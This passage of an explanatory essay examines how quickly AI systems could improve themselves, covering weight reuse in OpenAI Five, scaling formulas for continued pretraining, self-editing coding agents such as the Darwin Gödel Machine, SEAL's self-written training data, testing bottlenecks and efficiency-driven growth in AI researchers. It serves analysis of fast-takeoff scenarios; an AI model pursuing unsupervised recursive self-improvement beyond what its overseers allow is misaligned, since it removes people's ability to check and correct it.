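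An 8-billion-weight student with a 4-billion-weight teacher reached the teacher's level in 33–67% fewer updates than with ordinary reinforcement learning, and then surpassed the teacher. With the same saving, a successor that would otherwise need 30 days to catch up with the old model might need only 10 to 20. The saving at frontier scale could be quite different, and the lab would still have to pretrain the successor.

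### Further pretraining and larger networks

A lab that wants a better base can continue pretraining the old one, or enlarge it first by adding layers or widening the existing ones. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, carried out more than 450 small training runs to see how well this works. If the base has already trained on D₁ tokens and the lab adds D₂ more, the prediction error is

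error = A·D₁^(−α₁)·D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E,

where E is the irreducible error and the other constants are positive. A larger D₁ gives the new training a better start. But it also shrinks the exponent on D₂, so each additional token helps less.

The same formula indicates when a well-trained base becomes a disadvantage. Collecting the terms in D₁ gives it an exponent of −α₁ + α₃ log D₂. More base training reduces the final error only while this exponent is negative, which requires log D₂ to be less than α₁/α₃. If the lab plans to add more data than that, it would do better with a less trained base and, with enough added data, by starting from scratch. Liew and Kato caution that the formula has limits at extremely large token counts.

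In *Beyond Sunk Costs* (2025), researchers took versions of a model from different points in its training, added layers to each and trained them all further with the same amount of compute. The versions that had trained longest produced the best enlarged models. Liew and Kato's formula predicts this if the additional training is short enough, even though the result at first seems to contradict theirs. Apple's enlarged teacher also fits the formula, since it had only a trillion tokens of new training on top of 14 trillion.

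Post-training doesn't necessarily make up for a base model that has stopped improving. *EvoLM* (2025), which studied models with up to 4 billion weights, reports that the benefit of further general pretraining levelled off at about 80 to 160 tokens per weight. Beyond that point, more pretraining sometimes made models worse at particular tasks after post-training.

Reusing an existing model's weights is most useful for a quick, moderate improvement. A lab that wants a much better base model and is willing to train for a long time has less reason to keep them.

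### OpenAI Five: ten months of inherited weights

The longest well-documented case of a lab carrying weights through many design changes is OpenAI Five, a system that learned to play the video game Dota 2 by playing against itself. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner et al., 2019) describes a single training run from June 30, 2018 to April 22, 2019. During those ten months, the team changed the network, the rewards and the parts of the game that the system could handle, while the game's publisher kept changing the rules.

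To avoid starting again each time, the team modified the network so that the new version initially played as well as the old one, and then continued training it. The team called this surgery. When the game itself hadn't changed, the new network had to choose the same actions as the old one in every situation. One way to widen a network without changing its behaviour is to copy a neuron and halve the strength of both copies' outgoing connections.

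The team performed over twenty surgeries, about one every two weeks. One of them adapted the system to a new version of the game eight days before it played the world champions, which was too little time to train from scratch. The system won the match 2–0 on April 13, 2019.

After the match, the team trained a new network, Rerun, from scratch with the final design. Berner and colleagues report that this took two months and about 20% of OpenAI Five's compute, or roughly 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP compared with 6.7 × 10^22. Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five and was still improving when the team stopped training it.

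The paper's dates for Rerun, May 18 to June 12, 2019, span only 25 days, which conflicts with the two-month training time. The compute figures fit two months better. OpenAI Five averaged about 4.3 × 10^15 operations a second over 180 days of training, on one to three times as many machines as Rerun. Rerun would have averaged 2.5 × 10^15 over two months, which is consistent with that. Over 25 days it would have averaged about 6 × 10^15, more than OpenAI Five did with at least as many machines.

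Reusing the weights saved much time while the design was still changing. Berner and colleagues calculate that 20 fresh runs of two months each would have taken 40 months instead of 10, though they would probably have made fewer changes if each had required a fresh run. Reusing the weights also meant that the team always had a strong player to test the next idea on.

However, the inherited weights limited OpenAI Five, which levelled off at a lower skill level than Rerun. A lab that never trained a new model from scratch would eventually have a worse model than one that did. The team also could not have saved the ten months by training Rerun first, because it discovered Rerun's design by working on OpenAI Five.

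A self-improving AI lab might build on existing weights for frequent changes and train from scratch when those changes no longer bring worthwhile gains. Suppose a fresh run takes 100 days, and the lab then makes ten rounds of changes to the resulting model, each with 14 days of further training, before starting again. It gets eleven improved models in 240 days, or one about every 22 days, compared with one every 100 days if it trains every model from scratch.

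Those extra rounds would speed up self-improvement only if each one made the model better at AI research. OpenAI Five doesn't show whether they would, because it could only play Dota 2 and people designed all its surgeries.

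## Improvements that need no new training run

Further training of an existing model still takes days or weeks, but other changes to an AI system take effect within minutes. The first premise of the argument from training cycles is that these faster changes can't take a model far beyond the abilities it gained in training.

### The AI that rewrites its own code

The contrast between slow training and instant self-editing comes from an older picture of AI. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, described recursive self-improvement as an AI rewriting its own cognitive algorithms. He compared it to reinvesting the returns on a bond, which turns linear growth into exponential growth. He expected the process either to stall or to speed up sharply, and thought it unlikely to run at a pace that people could follow.

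Yudkowsky thought that, to improve itself, an AI would need to understand the theory of AI well enough to rewrite a leading textbook on it, as well as being able to edit its source code. But in his picture, an AI that has found a better algorithm can install it and become smarter straight away. That works if the AI's intelligence lies mostly in its code.

A reader objected in the comments that a working AI's code would probably be small and already well optimised. Its mind would consist of a vast number of learned coefficients, which the AI might hardly be able to reorganise, though it could still build a better successor. Another commenter replied that building a new AI and improving itself are much the same thing for an AI. That is true if building the new one is quick, but a three-month training run would delay the improvement by three months. *Recursive Self Improvement*, a reference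 page on the forum LessWrong, also gives neural networks as an example of a design for which self-improvement would be harder than for a "seed AI" built for the purpose.

Modern AI turned out much as the first commenter expected. A program that runs a language model can fit into a few hundred lines, while the 32 billion weights of the larger Olmo 3 model take up about 64 gigabytes at two bytes each. An AI that rewrote those lines could make the model run faster, but it couldn't simply switch to a better network design, because the old weights would be useless in the new network. Researchers can change single facts by editing weights directly, but nobody knows how to make a model generally smarter that way.

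### How soon each kind of change acts

Much of an AI system lies outside the weights, and small changes to the weights can also be quick. The table gives rough times for changes that need no new training run, not counting the time needed to think of a good change and test it.

| Change | Time to take effect | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| More thinking time per problem | Immediate | Uses more compute on every problem |
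| New prompts or tools | Seconds to minutes | Often helps with only some tasks |
| New code around the model | Minutes to hours | The model itself stays the same |
| More efficient running of the model | Hours to weeks | Gives more or faster copies, but not smarter ones |
| Light fine-tuning | Under a minute to days | Can damage other abilities |

### Gains measured as training compute

Comparing these gains with those from a larger training run requires a common unit. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, used the compute-equivalent gain:

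gain = C′/C,

where C is the compute used to train the model, and C′ is the compute that would have produced the same improvement through training alone. For example, a model with 6.7 billion weights learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It then beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks, although GPT-3 had about 20 times as much training compute. The gain on those benchmarks was therefore more than 20.

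| Enhancement | Gain | One-time cost, as a share of original training | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to use tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, maths and questions about time | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting the model to think step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| An agent that plans, remembers and retries (LATS) | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 times |
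| Rating 100 answers and submitting the best | Over 26 on a maths benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Training to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language benchmarks | 0.31% | Unchanged |

Most of the enhancements had a gain above 5. A lab can make these changes in days, and fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the original training compute. Effective compute has recently grown tenfold a year, so a gain of 5 is worth about eight months of progress and a gain of 20 about sixteen months.

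However, these enhancements help with particular tasks, while more training compute helps more broadly. Learning to follow instructions, for example, doesn't improve a model at everything as much as 3,900 times the training compute would. Davidson and colleagues relied on results from other papers, had little confidence in any single estimate, and left open how much the enhancements achieve together. Labs have also built several of them into ordinary training since 2023. Reasoning models already think step by step, so prompting them to do so probably adds much less than it once did.

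### Agents that edit the code around a fixed model

More recently, *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) let an AI system look for such improvements itself. The experiment was inspired by the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite will help. It replaced the proof with a test, because in practice most changes to an AI system can't be proved to be improvements.

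Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a fixed language model and two simple tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round:

1. The system picks an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few working descendants.
2. Another model reads the records of that agent's failures and suggests one improvement.
3. The agent edits its own code to make the change.
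4. The system tests the new agent on coding tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 edits, the best agent solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, up from 20% for the first agent. On the full version of Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents gave themselves more precise editing tools, made several attempts at a task, and used a model to choose the best attempt. Some of the improvement was general, since the agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot without evolving on that test.

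Zhang, Hu and colleagues also tried simpler versions to find out whether the self-editing mattered. The Polyglot scores here come from a sample of 50 tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edits the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

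When the starting agent made every edit, instead of the improved agents, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points. The full system gained 30 points, so recursion accounts for about 11 of them. The comparison favours the full system, because its SWE-bench run cost about $22,000, compared with $10,000 for the version with a fixed editor.

Performance still depends heavily on the model's weights. On Polyglot, replacing OpenAI's o3-mini with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the unimproved starting agent raised its score from 14.2% to 32.0%. That was slightly higher than the score the agent reached with o3-mini after 80 self-edits. The evolved agent scored only 33.3% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so most of the problems the edits had fixed were no longer problems with that model.

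The result on SWE-bench was the opposite. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19.0% in the starting agent, no better than its predecessor, so a lab that changed only the model would have seen no gain. In the evolved agent, it scored 59.5%. The first premise is therefore too strong as a claim about any particular task, because poor tools can keep a model from using abilities it has.

### A model that writes its own training data

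A self-edit can also change the weights. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a model writes the data for its own fine-tuning. In the main experiment, a model with 7 billion weights reads a short passage and writes down what follows from it. The system fine-tunes the model on the passage and these notes, then tests it on questions about the passage, which it can no longer see.

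SEAL also trains the model to write better notes, which is a small case of a system getting better at improving itself. The model writes several sets of notes for each passage. The system fine-tunes a copy of the model on each set, tests the copies, and then trains the model on the set that helped most.

| What the model trained on | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% |
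| The passage and its own notes, before learning to write better ones | 39.7% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| The passage and its own notes, after two rounds of learning | 47.0% |

After two rounds, the small model's own notes were slightly more useful to it than notes from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. Making and testing each self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds, so a model's weights can change without months of training.

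The change was modest, though. The model could already understand these passages when they were in its prompt, so SEAL mostly helped it remember them. As the model learned new passages, it gradually forgot earlier ones. The system also needs questions with known answers for every passage, which limits what it can learn from.

Zweiger and colleagues also tried a task closer to reasoning, in which a model with a billion weights chose how to fine-tune itself on visual puzzles. Its self-edits succeeded 72.5% of the time, up from 20% before it learned how to choose. But the team tested it on only eight puzzles, all of which they knew the model could solve with the right fine-tuning, and a method designed by people solved all eight. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up, points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that rewrites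 the code around the model. The paper limits self-edits to training data and settings because arbitrary ones are hard to construct and evaluate.

### Do the gains run out?

SEAL's gains began to level off after the second round. The Darwin Gödel Machine kept improving over its 80 edits, while the version with a fixed editor soon slowed down. Zhang, Hu and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have brought further gains, but they say the underlying model limits what their system can do. They would like future agents to rewrite their own training programs as well, but left this out because training a model takes so much compute.

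Ord expects the gains from fast improvement loops that leave the model fixed to level off, because each loop covers only a tiny part of what makes AI better at research. An agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold (the code around the model) may find some improvements, but he thinks this is very unlikely to lead to runaway improvement while the model stays the same.

Suppose the best possible scaffold would make a model four times as productive at research, and each weekly edit closes a tenth of the remaining gap. After 22 weeks the model is 3.7 times as productive as at the start, and later edits can't raise that above 4. If every new model had the same fourfold limit, long-run growth would come from the models, and self-edits would multiply productivity by a constant, though they would still speed up the research behind the next model. The limit could also rise with newer models, since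 Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained more from the evolved code than its predecessor did.

A system might avoid an early plateau by improving the way it looks for improvements. Liu and colleagues use the term "improver" for the mechanism that proposes, tests and selects changes, and treat it as separate from the agent that does the work. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents could edit their own code but not the rules for choosing which agent to edit next. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a later system called Hyperagents makes the modification procedure editable. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges agents by their whole line of descendants, so an agent that solves fewer tasks can still be chosen if it produces better successors. Both ideas could delay a plateau, but neither adds knowledge to the model's weights.

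### Testing an edit takes longer than making it

An AI that could edit itself instantly but needed a week of tests to learn whether an edit helped would have a generation time of about a week, because it could build on a tested improvement only 52 times a year. Trying 1,000 different edits on 1,000 copies and keeping the best one would probably make each gain larger, but there would still be only one round a week.

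A newly trained successor needs tests too. If its training run takes 100 days and the tests take a week, the self-editing AI completes about 15 rounds in the time it takes to train and test one successor. If the tests take three months, it completes only about two.

The AI could skip the tests, but this is risky unless it can predict the effects of its edits very reliably. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's run on SWE-bench, only 41 of the 80 new agents could still edit code. At that rate, an agent that made ten untested edits in a row would have about one chance in 800 of still working. If 99% of its edits left it working, the chance would be about 90%, and it could reasonably make several edits between tests. Better judgement about edits can therefore shorten each generation even if each test takes just as long.

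The run took about two weeks, with two edits at a time, so each round lasted a little over eight hours. Testing an agent on 60 tasks cost about $350. If testing stopped after the first ten tasks for agents that could no longer edit code, as the procedure intended, it accounted for roughly three quarters of the $22,000.

Small gains are the hardest to confirm. When an agent solves about 40% of tasks, a score based on 60 tasks has a standard error of about six percentage points, so a two-point gain from an edit can't be distinguished from chance. Detecting a rise from 40% to 45% at two standard errors takes about 780 independent tasks for each version, and detecting a rise from 40% to 41% takes about 19,000. Testing both versions on the same tasks reduces these numbers, but halving the gain still roughly quadruples the number of tasks needed. As the gains from a fast loop shrink, each further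 improvement therefore takes more compute to verify.

More chips can run those tasks in parallel but can't shorten a long one. Coding problems take minutes or hours, whereas judging whether an AI has become better at research may require whole research projects. Kirgis and colleagues gave the agents they tested on open-ended questions six days for each attempt. A week is therefore a reasonable guess for a serious test of research ability, and testing whether the AI chooses better long-term goals could take months.

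### More AI researchers on the same chips

Saturation is less of an obstacle if the AI works on running more efficiently. If 1,000 AI researchers find a way to run their model with half the compute, the lab can run 2,000 of them the same day, and those 2,000 can look for the next saving without waiting for a training run. Ord calls this a labour explosion, since the researchers become more numerous without becoming more intelligent. He regards it as a lower bound on what might happen, because the AI could also work on becoming more intelligent.

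Suppose the first doubling of running efficiency takes 30 days and each later doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, as it would if Ord's exponent r were 1.2. Four doublings would then fit in a 100-day training run, so the compute that ran 1,000 AI researchers at the start could run 16,000 by the end. Progress would accelerate throughout the run without a new model.

The main difficulty is that better code cannot push chips past their maximum speed. If the chips run at a tenth of that speed, better code can make the same calculations at most ten times as fast, and the lab in this example would reach that limit after about 85 days. It could go further by using less precise arithmetic or a smaller network. The smaller network would need training, but distillation can make that much shorter than a full run.

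The lab can also improve capability by using the compute it saves through efficiency gains to let each AI researcher think for longer. On the 2023 figures, a tenfold saving would free enough compute for step-by-step reasoning, which improved performance on many benchmarks by more than a ninefold increase in training compute would have. It is unclear whether even longer thinking would help as much relative to the compute it uses. The LATS agent used about 80 times as much compute, and Davidson and colleagues could establish only that its gain was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training compute. Current models also start from a higher level because they already reason at length.

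If the lab instead uses the whole tenfold saving to run more researchers, research becomes up to 3.5 times as fast, as in the distillation example. If the saving came at the start of a 100-day training run, then by the end of the run the lab could have a recipe for the next model that would otherwise have taken almost a year to develop. Training that model would take another run.
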